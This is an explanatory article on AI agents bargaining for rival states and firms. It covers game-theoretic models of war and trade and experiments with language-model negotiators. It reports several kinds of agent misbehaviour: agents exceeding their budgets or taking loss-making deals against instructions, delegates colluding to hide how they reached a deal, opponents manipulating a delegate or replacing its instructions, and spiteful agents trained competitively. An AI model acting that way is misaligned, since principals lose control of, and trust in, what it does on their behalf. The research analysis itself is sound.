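# AI Agents Negotiating for Hostile States and Firms

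## Principals, delegates and hostile bargaining

AI negotiating agents are programs that exchange offers and arguments with another party on someone's behalf. Most recent ones run on large language models, which learn to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text. The state, firm or person an agent negotiates for is its principal, and the agent is that principal's delegate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses "principal" in the same way, for any individual, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts.

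Most research on AI safety considers one system and one user. A negotiation between enemies adds a second system, which acts for someone who distrusts the first user and may wish them harm. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has covered this kind of bargaining since the mid-twentieth century and supplies most of the vocabulary.

The example used throughout is a dispute between two rival states, A and B, over a territory worth 100 to each. Each state appoints an AI delegate to bargain over how to divide the territory, and if the delegates fail to agree, the states fight.

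### What principals delegate today

Delegation has gone furthest in commerce. The trade press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals in large numbers, while the companies using them are still deciding how much authority software should have.

Diplomats have so far looked to AI mainly for help with preparation. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanzel and Voelsen, 2022) uses two case studies, one of them the 1929/30 talks on a German-Austrian customs union, to examine whether analysing information with AI could give negotiators a strategic advantage. An undated article from the Russian International Affairs Council describes the Cognitive Trade Advisor, a tool for trade negotiators whose assistant, "Adam", answers questions about trade agreements. According to the article,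 diplomacy would be among the last professions to be replaced by AI, if it ever is.

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign investment fund and is President Vladimir Putin's special representative for economic cooperation with foreign countries, described his own use of AI as a negotiator. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), a Russian news item that links to the state agency TASS, reports his remarks at length. Dmitriev said a negotiator can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make the text reflect the Russian position more fully and answer Russia's concerns with better arguments. Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026) records his warning that someone has to check the results and that people should make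 the decisions.

24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), a Ukrainian report, connects Dmitriev's remarks to a peace agreement with Ukraine, but its quotations from him include no mention of a particular negotiation. He also did not say which models he uses. АПН found it unclear whether he meant a Russian one, because shortly before he had spoken of discussing Russia with Grok, an American model. This matters because a negotiator who types a draft position into a foreign company's model may be showing it to that company.

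None of these accounts describes an AI settling terms with an adversary. Military use is also mostly advisory. Hammond and colleagues point to Palantir's language-model tools for battle planning, and expect that later systems might act as advisers or negotiators in high-stakes military decisions. Governments have set some limits in advance. For example, the United States and China have both said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two delegates in the territorial dispute go beyond reported diplomatic practice because their principals have authorized them to agree to terms.

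### The disagreement outcome and the bargaining range

A side's disagreement outcome is what it gets if there is no deal. For a firm this might be the price from the next-best supplier, while for A and B it is war. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes the whole territory, and each side loses 20 from fighting. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20.

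A does better than war under any deal that gives it more than 40. B does better than war under any deal that leaves it more than 20, so A's share must be below 80. Both states therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 80, and these deals form the bargaining range. The range is 40 wide because the two states together would lose 40 by fighting.

War is a costly conflict here, meaning that every side could have done better under some deal available to them. Even if states A and B dislike each other, a division of 60 to A and 40 to B would leave each 20 better off than fighting.

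### The Nash bargaining solution

The range does not determine which deal the delegates should choose. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer based on four conditions. No other deal should be better for one side without being worse for the other. The deal should treat the sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not change if a side's payoffs are measured in different units, or if options that the parties would not have chosen are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement outcomes.

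If A's share is *x*, A gains *x* − 40 and B gains (100 − *x*) − 20, or 80 − *x*. The rule therefore maximises

(*x* − 40)(80 − *x*).

At *x* = 50 the product is 10 × 30 = 300, at *x* = 60 it is 20 × 20 = 400, and at *x* = 70 it is 300 again. The Nash bargaining solution therefore gives 60 to A and 40 to B. When the payoffs add up to a fixed total, as they do here, each side gets its disagreement outcome plus half of what is left, so A receives 40 + (100 − 40 − 20)/2 = 60.

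The formula also explains why enemies invest in threats. Suppose A acquires a weapon that would raise B's cost of war from 20 to 40. B's disagreement outcome drops from 20 to 0, and the Nash solution moves from 60–40 to 70–30. A gains 10 without using the weapon, because failing to agree would now be worse for B.

Nash's rule is one proposal for choosing a deal, and delegates don't have to follow it. Hammond and colleagues note that theorists have proposed several principles for choosing one deal among many, and that the very idea of a "right" one is contentious. Suppose A's delegate demands 60 because Nash's rule gives A 60, while B's delegate demands 50 because equal halves seem fair. Both 60–40 and 50–50 lie inside the range, and either would avoid a war. But the two demands add up to 110, so there is no deal if neither delegate lowers its demand.

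### Competitors, hostile principals and pure opponents

Hostile principals have opposed interests and little trust, and no court or higher power can reliably hold them to a deal. Rival states are the standard example. Firms can come close where the law does not reach or a judgment would arrive too late. A buyer and a supplier also have opposed interests over price, but they are competitors rather than hostile principals, because whoever breaks the contract can expect a lawsuit and both usually have other customers to consider.

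Pure opponents are in a zero-sum contest, such as chess, where every unit one side gains is a unit the other loses, so no deal can leave both better off than the contest would. In the territorial dispute, a deal can benefit both sides even though their shares always add up to 100, because fighting destroys 40 that the deal would save. If war destroyed nothing, A could expect 60 from it and B 40, the bargaining range would shrink to the single division 60–40, and neither side would gain by agreeing to it.

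Ill will can also shrink the range. Suppose each state counts half of its rival's losses as its own gain. A will now refuse any share below about 53, because war would also hurt B, and B will refuse to let A have more than about 67. The range narrows from 40 to about 13. If each state values its rival's losses as highly as its own gains, only the division 60–40 remains, and both states are indifferent between accepting it and going to war. The dispute is then zero-sum in effect, although war still destroys 40.

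Hammond and colleagues leave zero-sum settings out of their account of failed cooperation, because there is no joint gain for the agents to miss. They also think such settings are fairly rare in the real world. That seems right for most wars and trade disputes, where both sides lose heavily if bargaining fails, though judging by the calculation above, whether a dispute is zero-sum depends on how much each principal wants to see the other suffer.

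### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Two small games describe most of what makes hostile bargaining hard. In the tables below, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

Suppose the delegates agree on a 60–40 split and both states promise to keep troops out of the border region. Each state can keep its promise or secretly rearm. Rearming costs money, but it lets a state take more than its share from a rival that has kept its word.

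| | B keeps the deal | B rearms |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 60, 40 | 45, 50 |
| **A rearms** | 70, 25 | 50, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A does better by rearming whether B keeps the deal (70 against 60) or rearms (50 against 45). B's payoffs have the same pattern, so both rearm. A ends with 50 and B with 30, although they would have had 60 and 40 if both had kept the deal.

Competitors can use a court to enforce a deal. If a court fined any violator more than 10, each state in the table would do better by keeping the deal, whatever the other state did. Hostile principals have no such court, so they need another way to make promises worth keeping.

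AI delegates may have an unusual reason to cooperate. A delegate that faces a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will choose as it does, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal. Rival delegates could well run on the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues report that some decision theorists defend this reasoning. The usual objection is that one delegate's choice does not cause the other's, so rearming is still the better choice whatever the copy does.

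The last hour of the talks, before there is any deal to break, resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each delegate can yield or hold firm. If both yield, they settle at 60–40. If only one holds firm, it wins a better deal. If both hold firm, there is war.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 60, 40 | 45, 55 |
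| **A holds firm** | 75, 25 | 40, 20 |

Here A's best choice depends on B's. A should hold firm if B will yield (75 against 60) and yield if B will hold firm (45 against 40). The game has two stable outcomes in which one side yields and the other holds firm, and each side prefers the one in which its rival yields. There is also an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, in which each delegate chooses at random and holds firm with probability 3/4. Both then hold firm in 9 cases out of 16, so rational play leads to war about 56% of the time.

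In a game of Chicken, a side gains an advantage if it can visibly rule out yielding. If A's delegate cannot back down and B's delegate knows it, B does better by yielding and getting 25 than by fighting and getting 20. B has the same reason to bind its own delegate, and if both sides do so before either learns what the other has done, they go to war. A commitment race is a situation in which each side gains by binding itself before it has learned or thought enough.

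### Whether a delegate serves its principal, and whether two delegates do well together

A faithful delegate tries to do what its own principal wants. AI researchers often call such a system "aligned" or "intent-aligned". Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" in this narrow sense, and mention that other writers use the word for systems whose conduct is good or beneficial in general. When principals are hostile to each other, a delegate can be aligned in the first sense but not the second. For example, if a state wants to ruin its neighbour, its faithful delegate will try to help it do so.

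A delegate's faithfulness concerns only its own side, while a good outcome depends on both delegates, so either can occur without the other. Two faithful delegates may each hold firm because that seems best for their own state, and the states may end up at war, leaving A with 40 and B with 20. Or B's delegate may persuade A's to accept 45 when it could have got 60. A's delegate has then served A badly, but the states are at peace and A has 5 more than if two faithful delegates had held firm and war had followed.

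Hammond and colleagues state that capable agents, each aligned with its own principal, can produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. They conclude that safety research should work on cooperation between agents as well as on the loyalty of each one. They concede that agents can do less when the principals themselves are egregiously at odds, and suggest that not deploying AI agents in such cases may at least avoid making the conflict worse. Hostile principals vary in how far their interests conflict. A and B would save 40 by agreeing, so good delegates can still do a lot for them.

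### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In a driving test described in the survey, two models trained on different national conventions had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. This risk applies more to one state's own agents than to rival states, which seldom share an objective so completely. A government's trade delegate and military delegate could fail in the same way if they work from different assumptions.

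In the survey's broad sense, conflict is any outcome between agents with partly opposed interests that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. By this definition, war between A and B is a conflict, and so is the wasteful peace in which both have rearmed. The survey's experimental example is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared a fishing lake, common pastures or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Current models are much more capable and may do better. However, while Hammond and colleagues expect better AI to reduce miscoordination, they think conflict and collusion may get worse as systems improve, because these problems come from the agents' incentives.

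Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen. The survey's standard case is firms that jointly raise prices at their customers' expense. Between hostile principals, collusion means cooperation between delegates that harms a principal or a third party entitled to protection. Two delegates would be colluding if they hid from their governments how they reached a peace deal, or if they settled the dispute by handing over a neighbour's land. A peace deal that both states want is not collusion, even if arms dealers lose business.

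Hammond and colleagues treat the causes of deception, escalation and commitment races as "risk factors", mechanisms through which the failures come about, so these three are not further categories of failure. Deception belongs with information asymmetries, where one side knows something that the other cannot check. If A's delegate knows that war would cost A only 10, it has a reason to say so, but a lying delegate has a reason to say the same, and B's delegate cannot tell them apart. The survey places escalation, a step to a more harmful or more dangerous level of conflict, under military conflict, with simulated crises as the evidence. It also places it under destabilising dynamics, where each agent's move sets off the other's faster than a person can intervene. Commitment races belong with problems of commitment and trust, since the power to make a promise believable also makes a threat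 believable.

One dispute can pass through several of these mechanisms in turn. A's delegate overstates the strength of A's army and demands a 75–25 split. B's delegate has heard such claims before and refuses. A border skirmish follows, and each side answers the other's strikes within minutes. By the time both governments would gladly accept 60–40, neither can convince the other that it would stop shooting.

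## Why faithful delegates can still end in conflict

If war leaves both states worse off than some deal would, two capable delegates, each serving its own state, ought to find that deal. The argument has five premises:

1. War costs both sides something, so there are deals that both prefer to it.
2. The delegates can work out which deals these are.
3. They can settle on one of them.
4. Both states will keep the deal afterwards.
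5. Each principal wants its delegate to take such a deal, and a faithful delegate does so.

Political scientists have tested most of these premises on human leaders. Much of what they found also applies to AI delegates, because the models they used already assume that negotiators make no reasoning mistakes.

### The deals that beat war

Suppose again that the territory is worth 100 and A would win a war with probability 0.6, but war costs each side 10 instead of 20. A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so any share for A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

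Fearon (1995) proved in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a range of settlements both sides prefer to war exists under three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer gambling, so half the territory for certain is worth at least as much to them as an even chance of all or nothing. Finally, it must be possible to divide the territory in any proportion.

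Fearon proposed three explanations for why two states would pass up a division that gives each of them more than fighting would: private information that a side has a motive to misrepresent, the inability to commit to a deal, and stakes that can't be divided. The proof undercuts two familiar explanations of war, that no world government exists to prevent it and that both sides expect to gain more than they lose, because neither explains why states would pass up such a division.

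### Two estimates of the same war

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from war and will accept no less. B believes it would win with probability 0.6, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and will concede at most 50 to A. No division satisfies both. If A's true chance is 0.6, any share for A between 50 and 70 would be better for both sides than war, but at least one delegate will reject it, and will be right to do so given its beliefs.

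The two sides can disagree somewhat about A's chances of winning and still reach a deal. Their costs of war add up to 20, so a deal is possible as long as A's estimate is no more than 20 percentage points above B's. Here the gap is 35 points, which is too large. If new weapons cut the cost of war to 2 for each side, any gap above 4 points would rule out a deal.

Better reasoning might narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argued that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. People with the same information may still disagree because wars are hard to forecast, and capable AI delegates might disagree less. But A's delegate and B's delegate will have different information. Each should realise that the other knows things it doesn't, and both could gain by pooling what they know, so we still need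 to explain why they don't.

Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan's spies had given it a clear picture of the Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own untested army. According to Fearon, nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. A perfectly faithful AI delegate working for Japan would have had the same two reasons not to reveal what it knew about Japan's strength.

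### Risking war for a better deal

War can also break out between states that agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose both know that A's chance is 0.6, but A doesn't know what war would cost B. A thinks the cost is 30 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. B would let A have up to 90 rather than fight if the cost is 30, but only up to 70 if it is 10.

A's delegate can make one final demand. If it demands 70, B accepts in either case. If it demands 90, A has a 60% chance of getting 90 and a 40% chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 74. A faithful delegate that maximises A's expected payoff therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

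Asking B what war would cost doesn't help, because B would say 10 whether or not that was true. Fearon showed that in a model of this kind, costless announcements generally leave the risk of war unchanged. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the Russian warnings that followed had little effect on German leaders. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, which a less determined state might not dare to do, but mobilisation can itself cause the war.

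*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. The example supports this, since the same demand for 90 ends in peace or war depending on a cost that A cannot observe. A could not have predicted which, even with a full record of the delegate's reasoning.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no procedure for an ordinary sale removes the problem behind the demand for 90, even if it gives neither side the last word.

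Their theorem concerns a seller with one indivisible object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but sees the other's value as a random draw from a continuous range. The two draws are independent, and the ranges overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about average gains. Either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money. Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

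The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. A broker could reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game by asking both parties for their true values and then playing their strategies for them, and neither would have a reason to lie. But to make every worthwhile sale happen, the broker must reward both parties for honesty, and those rewards add up to more than the value the sales create.

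Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. In one simple procedure, each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 does best to offer about 48, so they miss a sale that would have created a gain of 20. In this equilibrium, a sale happens only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. That rules out 7 out of 16 worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average.

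Greater skill would not solve the problem for AI delegates, because the theorem already assumes that both sides play as well as possible. Faithfulness is part of the problem, since a delegate that asks for 52 when the object is worth 40 to its principal is doing its job. Two delegates that cared only about the joint gain would name their true values and trade, but each would give up some of its principal's money by doing so.

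The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties dislike risk enough. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) proves that losses from missed sales need not exceed half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

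A buyer and a seller may not know whether any worthwhile deal exists, but two states that both lose by fighting know that one does, which makes peace easier. Fey and Ramsay adapted the mathematics to this case in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* and found that the kind of uncertainty matters. If the states are unsure only about each other's costs, some procedures never lead to war. In the example, a rule that always gave 60 to A and 40 to B would work, because both prefer that split to war whatever their costs are. But A expects 74 from making the final demand, so a faithful delegate who could make that demand would reject the rule.

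Fey and Ramsay found that if states are unsure about each other's strength and the losses from war are small enough, every procedure that leaves both sides free to refuse carries some risk of war. A split fixed in advance would have to satisfy each side even when it privately knows it is strong, and when war destroys little, there isn't enough to satisfy both. An outside power could still secure peace by paying a large enough subsidy.

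Language models also miss worthwhile deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models, each with a secret limit on what it could pay or accept. Even the strongest missed some gains, and the researchers cite the theorem as background to this finding. They also report that such models make plain mistakes, such as accepting deals at a loss. The model that conceded most readily got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals. The model that opened with extreme prices and conceded gradually did best on both measures. In these tests, a model that failed to reach a deal lost only the gain it would have made, so the results are weak evidence about how models would bargain under threat of war.

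### Deals that one side would later break

Suppose A and B have no secrets from each other. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 this year, and both states know that a new weapon will raise it to 0.9 next year. Whoever holds the territory will benefit for decades, so a single year's income is small compared with the territory's total value. If B fights now, it can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If B waits, A will be able to expect 90 − 10 = 80 from war and will accept no less, which leaves B with at most 20, so B attacks now.

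A would rather promise B a permanent 40 than fight this year, since keeping 60 is better than the 50 it can expect from war. But next year A could get at least 80 by breaking that promise, and B knows this. A's delegate can make the promise this year, but a faithful delegate will help A break it next year.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which here is the 20 that the two states save by not fighting. A's chance of winning rises by 30 points, so the states fight. If it rose only to 0.75, A could credibly leave B with 35, and B would wait.

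Powell showed that the same mechanism explains two other kinds of war that Fearon had described separately. One arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to hold back and B needs at least 45. Together they need 110, more than the 100 available. The other arises when the disputed land is a source of strength, such as high ground, so that whoever receives it can demand more the next time.

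Both states in these examples understand each other perfectly. As Fearon stressed, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

AI could cause large shifts of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but doubts that they would do so over AI for now, because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That reason weakens as AI systems get stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that the United States would find it hard to credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if they were confident that AI would give it such an advantage and that it would exploit it. If they were unsure, more modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

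### Stakes that cannot be split

Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could cause a war, but found this the least convincing of his explanations. States can add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, though the conventions of the time made that unthinkable.

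Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose the whole territory has to go to either state A or state B. A lottery that gives it to A with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average, while war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Both should therefore prefer the lottery. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing and can still expect 50 from war, so it has a reason to fight unless something binds it to the result.

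### Principals who want the conflict

The fifth premise can also fail, because some principals want to fight. Fearon's models treat each state as a single actor. He set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he considered them very important in practice. Suppose A's leader suffers none of the losses and expects victory celebrations, or the mere fact of being at war, to bring popularity worth 15. War is then worth 60 + 15 = 75 to the leader, but B will concede no more than 70. A delegate faithful to the leader therefore takes A to war, although one faithful to A's citizens would have accepted 60.

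In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) separate conflicts that principals want from other conflicts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If AGIs fight only when their principals want them to, preventing conflict requires changing the principals' motives, which a better-designed delegate won't do. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it leaves out much of what hostile states may do with AI.

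### When faithfulness is not enough, and when it is not needed

Clifton and colleagues call a conflict unendorsed if the principal, on reflection, would not have endorsed it at the time it deployed the delegate. Suppose A's government tells its delegate to get as much territory as possible, and the delegate demands 90 and starts a war. The war is endorsed if the government, after thinking it over, would have accepted a 40% risk of war, and unendorsed if it would have rejected that risk, even though the delegate was trying to obey. Because the test applies to the time of deployment, a delegate can't make a war endorsed by talking its principal into it later. Clifton and colleagues admit that "on reflection" is vague.

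They argue that two things must go wrong before faithful delegates fight an unendorsed war. First, the delegates must lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals want from it. Second, consulting the principals must fail to prevent the war. A delegate that asked its government before demanding 90 would often avoid the problem. But an earlier disaster might have cut the government off, or the delegate's advice might already have distorted the government's judgement. The government might also have approved a design years earlier that could never prove its intentions to a rival. In each case the delegate can be trying to do what its principal wants, so faithfulness alone is not enough to prevent an unendorsed war.

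Faithfulness may not be necessary for avoiding conflict either. Suppose developers train two delegates by rewarding whichever gets more than the other. Each can improve its score by harming its rival, and may come to want that harm for its own sake. Such spite leaves fewer deals that both delegates would accept, even if their principals bear each other no ill will. Developers could remove this one cause of war by not rewarding the delegates competitively, even if the delegates turned out to be unfaithful in other ways.

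One objection is that capable and faithful AI could do most of this research itself, later and much faster. Clifton and colleagues suggest that future AI do whatever research can wait. But they worry that early systems may make disastrous bargaining decisions before anyone has done the research, or may already be unfaithful by the time they could help. They show how such failures could happen but don't estimate how often they would.

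### Whether AI could inform and commit better than people

The best reason for optimism is that AI delegates might be able to do two things that human negotiators can't. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how they could let rivals inspect copies of them, which might reveal how strong a state is and what its delegate is bound to do. They could also jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If both methods worked, A could show B its true chance of winning and bind itself not to exploit next year's weapon.

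Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight. A state that pauses to build a more transparent delegate may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Early systems may be able to start a war before they can inspect one another or design a trustworthy successor. And a very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Even if AGIs could disclose and commit perfectly, a commitment race would remain a danger.

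More information can also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games an informed and helpful AI leaves its own side worse off on average. Suppose B would risk only a minor attack on A if it didn't know whether A's defences were strong or weak. When they are strong, A's AI has a reason to prove it, to deter B altogether. But then B can take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. If major attacks are bad enough, A would have done better with an AI that didn't know how strong the defences were. A could avoid this by committing the AI in advance to stay silent, but otherwise a helpful AI will reveal the defences whenever they are strong.

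Learning the truth does not always reveal an acceptable deal either. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain made concessions to Hitler while unsure how much he wanted. As the British government learned more, it became convinced that no concessions it was willing to make would satisfy him, and it went to war. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by missing information, because after a few years each side usually knows the other's strength and tactics well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

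AI may also add to the confusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI could enable deception and propaganda on a broad scale, including by third parties. Clifton cautions that a partial improvement in states' ability to commit could be worse than none, because if threats become somewhat more believable, states may make more of them and will then have to carry some out.

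## Whether the delegate serves its own principal

So far, A's delegate has usually wanted what A wanted and bargained well. In the original dispute, war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. If the delegate comes back with 45 when a good negotiator would have got 60, the deal is still better for A than war, so the terms alone give A's government no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

Four things could explain the missing 15. The government may have written a poor mandate (the instructions and limits it gave the delegate). The delegate may be a weak bargainer. B's side may have manipulated it. Or a third party, most obviously the company that built the delegate, may have influenced how it bargains.

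A faithful delegate can still serve its principal badly if it has a poor mandate or little skill. Manipulation may deceive a delegate that is still trying to help A, or it may replace A's instructions so that the delegate starts working for B. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, a more skilful model would fix weak bargaining, but it would also carry out a bad mandate more thoroughly. A principal may also deliberately give its delegate aims that differ from its own, and two delegates may side with each other against their principals, but these are separate problems.

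### Poor mandates

Suppose A's government tells its delegate to win as much territory as possible but forgets to mention some prisoners of war, whose return it values at 15. B would return the prisoners as part of a 60–40 split, but offers A 65 if it drops the subject. The delegate accepts, so A gets 65 instead of 75. The government can see from the record that the delegate followed its instructions and won more land than expected, and it discovers the loss only when someone asks about the prisoners.

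A mandate can also go wrong by including a limit. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy and sell real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each buyer had to get the lowest price it could within a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price once it fell within their budget, and the average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the most and least successful budget levels. Some of that gap would probably arise anyway, because a buyer with a low limit can only accept low prices. Still, if a government tells its delegate that it would accept anything above 40, the delegate may well settle for 42.

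Instructions about time can matter as much as instructions about price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who could make a product for 30 bargained with a buyer who could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be about 80 or 40 units. They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. In most experiments, both models' instructions specified how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay.

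Buyers got 71% of the gains on average when only the buyer was patient, and 40% when only the seller was. All the factors in the main experiment together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyers' share, and the patience settings accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

A firm can tell its delegate to be more or less patient than the firm really is. When waiting cost the firm little, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions overstated the cost of delay. As sellers, all nine did best on average with accurate instructions. Accurate instructions are therefore not always the most profitable, and a principal would have to test its own model to find out whether they are.

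An agent's tone also affects how well it serves its principal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, over matters such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal in talks that covered several issues. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one.

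These are correlations, and people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways. But the correlations suggest that a government that adds "be firm" to a mandate to get better terms could unknowingly raise the chance that the talks fail and war follows.

### Weak bargaining

Judging how well a delegate bargains requires knowing what a good bargainer would have done. Liang and Xu calculated this from a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. A seller in this equilibrium screens buyers by making an offer that a buyer with high demand will accept and a buyer with low demand will refuse, so the answer reveals which type of buyer it faces.

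The language models did not do this. When they sold and made the first offer, they proposed about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two levels of demand and suited neither. They took 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95% of the possible joint gain before losses from delay. After those losses they kept 66%, compared with 96% in equilibrium. A round between two models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this last comparison as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms would lose. Delay would matter much more to A and B if their armies were fighting during the talks.

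Some delegates also agreed to deals that lost money, despite instructions to refuse them. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the strongest. Nearly all the cases involved two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such deals most often, in 36% of its negotiations. In most cases, a buyer had overestimated its revenue.

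A firm can catch such deals with a simple program that recalculates the profit before anyone signs. A government can compare a deal with its own estimate of what war would bring, but that estimate may be badly wrong, as Russia's was in 1904.

An agent that negotiates well may still disobey its principal. OpenAI's o3 was the best overall negotiator in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues but went over budget in 2.7% of cases. The rate was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from this research in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

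Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of giving one side a much better delegate. Their baseline was talks in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both sides. Weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than in the baseline, and weaker sellers accepted 7–14% less. The seller's costs did not change, so its profit fell by a larger percentage than the price. The comparison covers only 39 cases with an average price of over $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate it.

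Similar differences appear when the goods are real. Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees let agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, trade their personal belongings. The more capable agents sold items for more and bought them for less.

Weak bargaining can be hard to see in a total score. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour and had private values for most colours. The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are purpose-built programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse.

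In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain and GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% across all versions by proposing trades that favoured themselves, even though these were often refused. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted.

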